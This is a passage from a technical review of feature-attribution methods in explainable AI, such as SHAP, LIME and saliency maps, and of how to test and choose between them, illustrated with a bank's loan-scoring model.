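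They advise choosing a method by type of data. For continuous quantities they recommend methods that add small amounts to the input, such as SmoothGrad, and for yes-or-no inputs they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. They conclude that none of the eight methods is suitable for other discrete inputs. But a loan file may contain all three types, such as an income, whether there is a guarantor, and the number of missed payments.

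The advice also depends on Han and colleagues' criterion for success, that a method applied to a weighted sum should return its weights. If a scorecard awards 2 points for every £1,000 of income, an applicant with £30,000 gets 60 points for her income. The gradient returns the weight, 2, while KernelSHAP, with zero income as its baseline, returns the 60 points. By that criterion, KernelSHAP fails here, but the applicant may well have wanted to know about the 60 points.

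### Settings that change the answer

After choosing a method, users still have to choose its settings, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the reference cases for SHAP. SHAP software usually averages over a sample of past applicants. In the example above, if everyone in the sample had neither a high income nor a guarantor, the two Shapley values would be 0.5 each. If only a fifth of the sample had neither, and the rest had a guarantor but a low income, the values would be 0.1 each, even though the model and its decision are the same.

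Developers also have to decide how to fill in a missing input. For example, a bank's model might use only income, and customers with senior job titles might earn more. If the software fills in missing incomes at random from all customers, job title scores zero, which is correct in the sense that the model never uses it. If it fills them in from customers with the same job title, job title gets a positive score for a senior applicant because it carries information about her income. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between explanations of the same kind to this choice and to how a method counts the joint effects of several inputs.

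An explanation method can also give conflicting results for images when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies models that detect floods in radar images, using a method that covers part of the image and measures the effect on the model's output. The method's scores can change depending on how it covers that part.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that comparing methods is informative only if they use the same reference, way of filling gaps and kinds of change to the input. A plain saliency map and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. Some of the conflicts that data scientists reported in the interviews probably arose from such differences, which makes those results somewhat less alarming.

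But the problem remains for the applicant, who gets one letter that usually won't mention the reference sample. If two defensible settings attribute the decision to different inputs, the bank can send whichever reason is less awkward.

### Could methods be made to agree?

Some researchers try to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give more similar explanations. *GRANITE* looks for groups of cases in which explanations already agree, without changing the model. *XALIGN* (2026) instead argues that conflicts offer insight into the model, and that software should help people investigate them.

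Of these, investigating the conflict seems the safest, because agreement is weak evidence that an explanation has answered the user's question. In the guarantor example, occlusion and one of the Shapley calculations both gave each advantage a score of zero, but for different reasons. A developer who took this agreement as confirmation would still not know what would happen if the applicant lost both advantages. Training for agreement might still help if it makes the model simpler. Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression, a simpler kind of model.

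Even if every method agreed, the explanation could depend on which model the bank trained. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, argue that even retraining the same type of model can swap the ranks of two closely correlated inputs, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. A faithful method should show such differences if the models work differently. But an applicant who is told that her debts were the main reason for a decision might have been told it was her income if the bank had used another, equally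 accurate model.

### What a score cannot tell the user

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger result about two properties that researchers often cite in favour of SHAP. One is completeness, which is SHAP's rule that the scores add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

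The other property is linearity, which means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can tell from such scores how the model would respond to a change in one input. The applicant, for example, might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her chances. They treat this as a test between two hypotheses, one that the model raises its estimate when income increases and the other that it lowers it. The user has to choose between them by looking only at the scores.

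The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the input must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the reference cases must lie outside the range of changes she is considering. This holds easily for income but not for a yes-or-no input such as whether she has a guarantor. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a wide choice of simple behaviours further away. Neural networks of moderate size are this flexible, but scorecards are not.

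Under these assumptions, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. The user's success rates on the two models that are hardest for her, one of each kind, add up to at most 1, a total she could match by tossing a coin.

For example, if income is a model's only input, completeness forces income's score to equal the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. If her prediction is 70% and the average is 50%, the score is 20 percentage points, whether the prediction rises or falls with income near hers. With more inputs, changing a model's predictions for very different applicants can change her scores, even if its predictions for applicants similar to her stay the same. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the class has both.

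This describes the worst case. Real training doesn't produce arbitrary bends, so the scores might still be informative about the models banks use. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions revealed the effect of raising or lowering an input by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

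The experiment is limited evidence against SHAP because it relied on a crude way of reading the scores. The researchers took a high score to mean that raising the input would raise the output, which they say is how published applications use SHAP. But if a model always rewards income, an applicant with a below-average income still gets a negative SHAP score for it. Someone who understood that the score compares her with the average wouldn't conclude that she should earn less. The experiment therefore shows that a common way of using SHAP fails. The theorem covers every way of using the scores, but only in the worst case.

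*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) is similarly critical of explanations of single decisions. It argues that people can deduce nothing tangible about the model from them unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that similar cases get the same explanation. It also questions whether these methods, in their current form, are appropriate under the EU's AI Act.

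Most attribution methods can still correctly identify a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes to an input, the gradient can be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to that input. For larger changes, they recommend changing the input and rerunning the model as many times as necessary, which takes very little computation for a loan model.

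### Different uses need different properties

A developer who knows exactly what each method computes still needs to know what the explanation is for. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers to rate the importance of 12 properties of explanations from 1 to 5, with separate ratings for different uses of an explanation. The crowd workers had experience of investing, and most knew little or nothing about explainable AI. The specialists considered five applications between them, including loans, hiring and medical diagnosis. Their ratings varied significantly with the use of the explanation but not with the application.

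The averages below combine both groups for three of the uses. "Coverage" means the explanation includes everything the system considers. Liao and colleagues call this "completeness", but it is unrelated to whether scores add up.

| Property of the explanation | Learning what the system can do | Making a decision | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
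| Coverage | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Shows the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Open about its own limits | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |

The bank's auditor would therefore want a long and thorough explanation, even if it was hard to read. A loan officer with a queue of applications would give up coverage for an explanation that was easier to follow and also showed how certain the model's prediction was. Few methods could satisfy both. For debugging, which only the specialists rated, stability (whether explanations remain consistent for similar cases) came second after faithfulness.

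The two groups differed on some points. Crowd workers rated tailoring an explanation to the user at 3.88 on average across all uses, while specialists rated it at 3.14. Specialists cared more than crowd workers about being able to ask follow-up questions when making a decision. Liao and colleagues suggest that these differences may reflect what is fashionable in research, or the groups may have understood the terms differently.

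The survey gives limited support to the claim that requirements change with use. Faithfulness scored above 4 in every column, so it was important throughout. The samples were small, and respondents rated what they thought they would need without using any explanations. They may have misjudged their needs, just as the data scientists confidently misread SHAP charts.

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A developer would measure a method on all 12 properties, multiply each result by the property's importance for the intended use, and add them up. But some properties, including how well an explanation communicates uncertainty, have no established measure. The weights for different uses are also quite similar, so the total would probably rank methods in much the same order for the auditor as for the loan officer. And adding the results lets a method make up for poor faithfulness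 by being easy to read. In *Clash of the Explainers*, Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou (2023) propose software that chooses a method to suit the person receiving the explanation, but they have not tested it on people.

### Does a narrow task solve the problem?

One reply is that nobody needs a method that is best for everything. If the bank states precisely what it wants to know, it can rank the methods by how well they provide that information. The theorems are consistent with this. Han and colleagues point out that once someone has chosen a neighbourhood and a measure of error, the best explanation is the one that fits best. Bilodeau and colleagues urge researchers to define the end task concretely. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) traces the history of methods for images, text and graphs, and finds that in each case later tests gave inconclusive or contradictory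 results about which version was reliable. In the dispute over text, for example, researchers found that a model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, explained its output better in some language tasks than in others.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Suppose the applicant asks whether the bank would have approved her with another £5,000 of income. The bank can find out by rerunning the model with the higher income, and it can score any explanation method against the result. It could also test whether the model uses postcode by swapping postcodes among refused applications and counting how many decisions change.

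But once the question is this precise, the bank hardly needs an attribution method, because it can answer the question by running the model. The counterfactual tools described earlier do something similar when they search for a change that would reverse the decision. Someone also has to settle details such as whether an extra £5,000 comes from a pay rise or a new job. If it comes from a new job, the bank would have to reset her years of employment too. When many inputs change together, there are soon too many combinations to try them all.

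Attribution is more useful when the user doesn't yet know what to ask, as when LIME drew attention to the word "Posting". To compare methods for this, the bank could plant faults in a test model and rank the methods by how many faults its developers find with each.

The loan officer is harder to help in this way. He wants to know whether something is wrong with the recommendation in front of him, and he usually has neither the time nor the software to run experiments. The bank could still give him a narrow task, such as overriding the model when it is wrong. But the right answer then depends on whether applicants repay, and the ranking of methods depends on what the officer does with each explanation, and no one can calculate either from the model.

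## What can be tested without asking people?

The bank can check a good deal about an explanation before showing it to a loan officer. Automatic tests change the model, its input or its training data, and measure the effect on the explanation or the output. Most cost far less than a user study, and they avoid people's tendency to reward plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

Explanations are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer. If the bank knew which inputs its model relied on, it wouldn't need the explanation. So each test checks for something a faithful explanation should do, but unfaithful explanations can sometimes do it too.

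### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should at least depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took trained image classifiers and replaced their learned weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing learned was left. At each stage they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original:

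$$s = \text{sim}\bigl(E(x, f_{\theta}),\; E(x, f_{\theta'})\bigr)$$

Here *E* is the explanation for image *x*, *θ* are the learned weights, *θ′* are the scrambled ones, and sim measures similarity, for example by rank correlation. A method passes this test, called model randomisation, if *s* is low.

Plain gradients passed the test, and so did GradCAM, which scores regions of the picture using one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues compare its maps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. Such outlines are convincing because people who recognize a bird in the map assume that the model detected it.

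They also scrambled the labels instead of the weights, training a network on wrongly labelled pictures until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could still only guess on new pictures. The bank could do the same by shuffling the repayment records among its past borrowers and training a second model on the result. If applicants get the same reasons from both models, the reasons have nothing to do with who repaid.

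The result can depend on how the researcher measures similarity. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several rounds of scrambling. The maps still correlated with the original map if the researcher ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

Passing a randomization-based sanity check proves little about an explanation method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise does extremely well, because two unrelated noise maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass.

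A failure is also weaker evidence against a method than it seems. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a correct map for a trained network may look like the map for a random one. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the untrained one. Their evidence is mostly example maps, which is a weakness because maps easily mislead the eye. But Binder and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some false failures. If a network's lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the lake can't affect the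 output, whatever the upper layers do. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized.

### Deleting the important inputs

A deletion test removes inputs in the order of importance that the explanation gives them and records the model's output after each removal. If the explanation has found what the model relies on, the output should fall quickly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, summarise the result as the area under the curve. For *n* inputs, joining the points with straight lines, this is

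$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_{k-1}) + f(x_k)}{2}$$

where *x*₀ is the full input and *x*ₖ is what remains after *k* removals. Lower is better.

Suppose a model's score is 0.5*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c* and all three inputs equal 1, so the score starts at 1. Removing *a*, *b* and *c* in that order lowers it to 0.5, then 0.2, then 0. Averaging the scores before and after each removal gives 0.75, 0.35 and 0.10. The mean of these three values is 0.40, which is the area under the curve of score against the fraction of inputs removed. The reverse order lowers the score to 0.8, 0.5 and 0, which gives an area of 0.60. A random order gives 0.50 on average, so an explanation's ordering is better than random only if its area is below 0.50.

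An insertion test instead starts with all inputs blank and adds them back, most important first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. Here, the correct order raises the score from 0 to 0.5, 0.8 and then 1, which gives an area of 0.60.

Both areas depend only on the order. An explanation that gave *a* 98% of the credit would still get 0.40 on the deletion test. To catch this error, a tester can remove one input at a time and compare each drop in output with that input's score. Removing *a* cuts the output only by half, so 98% is far too high.

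It is also hard to compare areas between cases. The earlier model approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor. For an applicant with both, its output stays at 1 after the first is removed and falls to 0 after the second, regardless of the order, so every explanation gets an area of 0.75. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) discusses a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27, and interprets this as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model stops recognizing the albatross. That is right if the probability drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, but the area would be the same if the probability fell steadily and reached zero after 54% of the pixels had been removed.

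A more serious problem is that the altered inputs can be unlike anything in the training data. Deleting the applicant's income means replacing it with something, often zero. After a few deletions, the file might describe a homeowner with no income, no job title and eight years at the same employer. No past borrower looked like that, so the training data doesn't determine how the model should score her. If the predicted probability of repayment drops sharply, the cause may be that income mattered or that the file no longer makes sense.

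In pictures, whatever replaces the hidden pixels can itself create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if a tester reveals an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background, the model may classify it as a balloon. For insertion, they therefore start with a blurred copy of the picture. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blur hides. They describe the aim as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. By that standard, a map could score well by finding pixels whose removal disrupts the model's prediction, even if the model hadn't relied on them.

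### Retraining after the deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. A network that classified 76.68% of the pictures correctly fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of each picture was replaced with a constant colour. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because they were unlike the pictures it was trained on.

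Hooker and colleagues created a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester uses the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture by importance, replaces the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. The lower its accuracy on the altered test pictures, the better the ranking. The test takes a lot of computing. To compare 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs, they created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

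A small artificial dataset shows what retraining adds. Only four of its 16 inputs were informative, and the researchers deliberately tested a bad ranking that listed those four as least important. In the ordinary deletion test, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the other 75% of inputs were gone and the test began removing the informative ones.

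On the photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random. Two less familiar methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Both compute maps for many noisy copies of a picture. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

But ROAR tests the explanation on a different model from the one it explains. If income and job title carry the same information, a new model trained without income can use job title instead and be just as accurate. The bank's own model might rely entirely on income, and then a faithful explanation would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest measuring accuracy at many levels of deletion to spot the sudden fall when the last copy of the information is removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network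 Visualization* (2019) notes another weakness, that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, for example when they form the shape of a bird.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring each map before running the test usually improved its ROAR score. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the score by lowering the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. A different smoothing filter did so in 74. Some of the differences were small, and the 81 comparisons came from only three datasets, but the direction is too consistent to be chance.

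The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. On a collection of bird photographs, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy. Removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%, because a large hole is harder to fill in than scattered gaps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the maps may also explain part of those methods' success.

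Song and colleagues also prove that the problem isn't limited to images. Their two-input example can be adapted to lending. Suppose that only income predicts repayment, but a badly trained model relies on the application's reference number. A faithful method ranks the reference number first. If the bank deletes that number and retrains, the new model predicts repayment well from income, so the faithful method gets a bad score. A method that ignored the model and always ranked income first would get an excellent score. ROAR measures which inputs are informative about repayment, which may not be the inputs a flawed model uses.

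### Small changes to the input

If two applications are nearly identical, their explanations should be too. A common measure of stability takes the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, over all inputs *x′* in a small neighbourhood *N*(*x*):

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

A low value is good. If the main reason given for refusing an applicant changes from income to missed payments when her income rises by £50, either the explanation method is erratic or the model is behaving oddly.

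An explanation can be perfectly stable and still worthless, as when a letter gives every applicant the same three reasons. A faithful explanation can also be unstable, because a small change in the input can cross a threshold in the model and change its output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) therefore cites advice to check that the output stays the same before comparing explanations.

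Even that isn't always enough. Suppose the bank counts an income of £45,000 as high, and two applicants with guarantors earn £45,100 and £44,900. The model approves both. Relative to an applicant with neither a high income nor a guarantor, the higher earner's Shapley values are 0.5 for income and 0.5 for the guarantor, while the other applicant's are 0 and 1. The explanation should change this sharply, because only the higher earner would still get the loan without her guarantor.

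Somebody also has to decide what counts as a small change. An extra £50 of income is presumably small, but one more missed payment may not be, even though the number of missed payments can't change by less than one.

### Data with a known answer

The most direct solution is to build a case where the right explanation is known. The bank could apply its explanation method to a scorecard as if it were a black box and compare the result with the actual points. Or it could invent 10,000 applicants whose repayment depends only on income and missed payments, train a neural network on them, and see whether those two inputs come top. If *R* is the set of inputs that matter and there are *k* of them, a simple score is

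$$\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E) \cap R\,|}{k}$$

Nauta and colleagues describe an example with artificial pictures of flowers. The classes differ only in the colour of one part of the flower, so a good map should highlight that part.

A method that fails such a simple test is a poor candidate for anything harder. The test assumes that the network learned the intended rule. If the invented applicants with low incomes also tend to live in certain postcodes, the network may have learned to use postcode instead, and a map that correctly shows this would be marked down. Nauta and colleagues recommend checking that the model's accuracy is almost perfect, but this helps only when no other input could produce the same accuracy.

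A pass on invented data may not carry over to the real model either, because invented data usually contain a few clean rules, while the bank's records contain hundreds of weak, overlapping ones.

### Can explanations reveal a fault nobody suspects?

Tests with known answers can also come closer to what developers want from explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted misleading cues in training pictures and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to a user who didn't know what to look for. Feature attribution, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training examples were all ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also indicated that models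 relied on a cue when they didn't.

A text classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" was easier to spot because LIME lists words by name, and anyone can see that this one is out of place. A blur has no name or location, so a map that highlights the background could mean many things. Concept-based methods such as TCAV have a more basic limitation, because the user must supply examples of the concept and so must already suspect it. A loan model probably falls between the text and image cases, because a reference number would stand out in a list of inputs but a false pattern spread over ten ordinary financial columns would not.

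*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and its full title says that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown cues. It looks at how far explanations of models with a planted cue diverge from explanations of models without one. A divergence would show that the explanations contain information about the cue. But a developer normally has no clean copy of the model for comparison, and would still have to notice and understand the difference.

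### How many properties are there to test?

People have asked for more from explanations than faithfulness and stability. Nauta and colleagues condensed the properties discussed in the literature into twelve, listed here as they would apply to a loan decision.

| Property | What it means for the bank's explanation |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The reasons match what the model did (faithfulness) |
| Completeness | The reasons cover everything that affected the output |
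| Consistency | The same application always gets the same reasons |
| Continuity | Similar applications get similar reasons (stability) |
| Contrastivity | The reasons for a refusal differ from those for an approval |
| Covariate complexity | The reasons use ideas that people understand |
| Compactness | The explanation is short |
| Composition | The format and order are clear |
| Confidence | The explanation indicates how certain it or the prediction is |
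| Context | The explanation suits the reader's needs and expertise |
| Coherence | The reasons fit what the reader already believes (plausibility) |
| Controllability | The reader can question or correct the explanation |

They then examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences. As mentioned earlier, one in three relied only on a few examples that looked reasonable. User studies appeared in 22% of the papers, but fewer than a quarter of those studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field. Quantitative measures were more common, at 58%, and some papers included both kinds of evaluation.

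The 58% figure makes evaluation look more thorough than it was, because 73 of those 181 papers measured only one property, most often coherence. Measuring coherence alone shows how plausible an explanation is, but not whether it is faithful. However, the share of papers that relied on anecdote was falling over the period.

The list of properties has kept growing. At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, Timo Speith presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications, in which he had found nearly 250 proposed properties. Many of these are synonyms or overlap, according to the seminar's report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly in *Explainability in Focus*, so there are fewer than 250 separate things to test.

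"Fidelity" is confusing because researchers use it in two senses. Stumpf and colleagues use it to mean faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues use it for how often a simple stand-in gives the same output as the model, and warn that this is different from faithfulness. If most of the bank's poorer applicants live in a few postcodes, the rule "refuse anyone who earns under £35,000" might agree with a model based on postcode 95% of the time. The rule would have high fidelity in the second sense but give the wrong reason for the model's decisions.

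### When the tests disagree

Software has made it easy to run many tests. Quantus, a Python toolkit, collects more than 30 measures of explanation quality. OpenXAI combines a smaller set with synthetic data and public leaderboards of explanation methods. LATEC, a 2024 benchmark, applied 20 measures to 17 methods. The measures often conflicted, so a method's rank could depend on which measures the researcher chose.

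The studies above tested plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation in four ways. The third, an occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, covers parts of the picture with a blurred copy and checks whether the output changes most where the map is strongest.

| Test | Plain gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled weights, standard pictures | Passes | Fails |
| Scrambled weights, specially built tasks | Passes | Passes |
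| Occlusion | Worse of the two | Better of the two |
| Deletion with retraining | No better than random | No better than random |

The studies used different networks and pictures, which could explain some of the conflict. But Binder and colleagues ran both scrambling and occlusion themselves and still got opposite rankings.

The tests measure different things, so some disagreement between them is reasonable, as it is between explanation methods. But because they disagree, a researcher with a new method and 30 measures to choose from can probably find one on which it scores best. Choosing the measure before seeing the results would reduce this problem. So would reporting results for a random ranking and an edge detector alongside those for the new method, as Hooker and colleagues did.

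### What a good score leaves open

The tests are better at ruling methods out than at choosing between them. If SHAP, with the bank's settings, gives the same reasons for the real model and for one trained on shuffled repayment records, the bank shouldn't use it to explain lending decisions. The bank also shouldn't use a method that can't find the two inputs that matter in an invented dataset, or one whose ranking of inputs does no better than chance when the bank deletes inputs and fills the gaps with realistic values. Stumpf and colleagues put such checks before user studies, which seems right because loan officers' time is expensive and their opinion of an unfaithful explanation could only mislead the bank.

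However, all these tests compare the explanation with the model, while the loan officer wants to know whether the model is right about the applicant. For the applicant whose payslip shows £38,000 but whose file says £30,000, "low income" is a faithful explanation of the refusal and could get the best possible deletion score. It helps only if it prompts the officer to check the payslip. It might just as easily reassure him, since low income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan.

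Presentation also matters, but the deletion test doesn't measure it. The same SHAP scores could appear as a ranked list of three inputs or as a chart of forty, and the deletion area would be identical because the test uses only the order of the inputs. An officer with a queue of applications might read the list and ignore the chart.

Some researchers replace the officer with a program. Nauta and colleagues call this a simulated user study. The program uses synthetic data to score how useful an explanation would be for a user's task. This can show that an explanation contains the information the task requires. But the bank needs to find out how an officer will respond to each explanation, and in a simulation the researcher has to decide that in advance.

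## What guidance exists, and how far does it take a practitioner?

The bank's developer can draw on researchers' lists of questions to put to users, forms to fill in, decision trees and ranking software, and on principles and laws from governments and standards bodies. The developer has to find out what the reader of an explanation needs, choose methods that might supply it, and test whether they do. The advice on needs and testing is fairly concrete, but the advice on choosing methods is much less detailed, and the official texts mostly leave that choice to the bank.

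### Finding out what the reader needs

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as an answer to a question, so they start from what users might ask. They sorted existing explanation methods by what the user sees, ignoring differences that matter only to data scientists, then worked out which questions each kind of method can address. Four other specialists reviewed the result. The table applies their six types of question to the loan.

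| Question | In the loan case | Kinds of method that can address it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model treat applicants in general? | Importance scores for the whole model; a tree or rules that approximate it |
| Why | Why did it refuse this applicant? | SHAP or LIME scores; rules; similar past cases; counterfactuals |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve her? | Counterfactuals; an approximating tree or rules |
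| What if | What if she earned £5,000 more? | A plot of the output against one input; an approximating tree or rules |
| How to be that | What would she have to change to get the loan? | Counterfactuals; a plot of the output against one input |
| How to still be this | How far could an approved borrower's income fall before the model refused him? | Rules for the single case; similar past cases; a plot of the output against one input |

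Three more categories cover questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance, and a plain description can answer them. A loan officer who wants to know how often the model is wrong about self-employed people needs the error rate from past cases, which no explanation method will provide.

A product team can go through the list with users and mark the questions that matter to them. Liao and colleagues built the list as a prompt for interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM, then used the interviews to extend it. They did not claim that the first version was complete. The interviews could show whether the questions made sense for real products, but not whether teams that use the list end up with better explanations. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (Vlases and Morrison, 2026) cites a later study in which some of the questions were hard to tell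 apart.

The list also narrows the choice more for some questions than for others. Liao and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of method. If the applicant asks what she would have to change, three of the nine can help. If she asks why the model refused her, seven can. Unfortunately, most refused applicants will ask "why", and many of them will mean something more specific.

*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) describes other approaches, in which the data scientist asks what the person is trying to achieve instead of asking about explanations. The data scientist then writes a short scenario of where and when an explanation would help. For example, the applicant might open the refusal letter at home with her payslips nearby, which suggests that the letter should contain figures she can check against them.

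### Matching needs to methods

Vermeire and colleagues, several of whom worked at the insurer AXA, designed an "ID card" for explanation methods to help match what people need with what methods provide. It records the models and data a method works with, what its explanations contain, whether code is available, and how the method produces its results. A second card, with a questionnaire, records the use case, the person's background, the information they want and any constraints, such as privacy.

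The data scientist then has to compare the two cards without a general rule for matching them. Vermeire and colleagues say no such rule exists, because one property of a method can serve several needs and one need can depend on several unrelated properties. They ask the specialist to work out the match for each case and record the reasons and risks. They had tried the needs card on real cases and revised it, but had not yet tested whether the matching led to good choices. They also expected researchers to fill in the ID cards, which they admit is laborious.

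Still, it would be better for the bank to write down why it chose SHAP and what it gave up than to choose it for its popularity, since an auditor could at least challenge the written reasons.

Decision trees give quicker answers. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes several such tools alongside its own.

 eXplego asks a developer two to five questions about the data and the kind of explanation wanted, then names one of 13 methods, with a plain description and links to software. It covers only tabular data, which would suit the bank. AI Explainability 360, a software toolkit, has a similar tree for 21 methods and includes two measures of explanation quality. AutoXAI goes further by tuning a method's settings against measures the user picks, but it covers only LIME, SHAP and a method that returns typical examples.

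A tree can stop the developer from choosing a method that doesn't work with her data, or one that explains the whole model when she wanted to explain one refusal. But eXplego bases its recommendation on her answers, not on a test of her model. If two methods suit a table of financial facts and a single decision, she can't tell from the questions which is more faithful to the model.

The 2025 paper's own software has two stages. The first filters a list of 113 methods by features such as the type of data. In the second, the developer uploads each remaining method's scores on measures she has chosen, then weights the measures. She can enter the weights herself, compare the measures in pairs, or let a formula give more weight to measures on which the methods differ. The software ranks the methods with ten formulas and combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a method one point for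 every method ranked below it in each ranking.

The developer has to supply the scores, which is most of the work. The ranking can only be as good as these scores, as one of the paper's three demonstrations shows. Seventy people aged 18 to 22 rated explanations of a model that detects hateful images, and the software chose LIME. Trustworthiness had the heaviest weight, 0.476, on the grounds that users need to trust that the explanation is not misleading. But all five scores were questionnaire ratings, and for trustworthiness people were asked whether the explanation gave them more confidence in the model's decision, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation could have won.

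Another demonstration compared four explanation methods on German credit data, using 23 measures. SHAP came first with 29 of a possible 30 points, and LIME came second with 20. But when the software repeated the rankings 200 times with changed weights, LIME came first in 81.5% of the repeats and SHAP in 15%, so the paper calls LIME the more robust choice.

That conclusion depends on how large the changes were. With 23 measures, the average weight is about 0.043, but the software raised or lowered every weight by up to 0.4, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. Raising them by 0.4 makes all the measures count almost equally, and lowering them by 0.4 gives the three smallest weights to the three measures that originally mattered most. With the two smallest changes, 0.021 up or down, SHAP came first in 18 of 20 rankings in the paper's appendix. A developer who was fairly sure of her weights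 should therefore have stayed with SHAP, while one who had no idea which measures mattered had some reason to prefer LIME.

Even a method that robustly ranks first may be a poor one, because the software ranks methods without setting a minimum standard. It would still rank one first if all four were bad.

Vlases and Morrison want to relieve the user of the choice. They represent a user's uncertainty, *ω*, as the input, the model's output and the gap in the user's understanding. Of all the available techniques, only some would fill that gap, and they call this group *E*\*(*ω*). The selection problem occurs when the technique chosen, *ê*, is not in the group:

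$$\hat{e} \notin E^*(\omega)$$

They argue that this will happen often, because people think in ordinary questions while software offers a list of techniques, and nobody can assume that users know which technique answers their question. A developer who chooses the technique in advance may not know what the user will ask. Two loan applicants can also ask the same question for different reasons, one to get a loan next year and the other to find out whether the bank has made a mistake.

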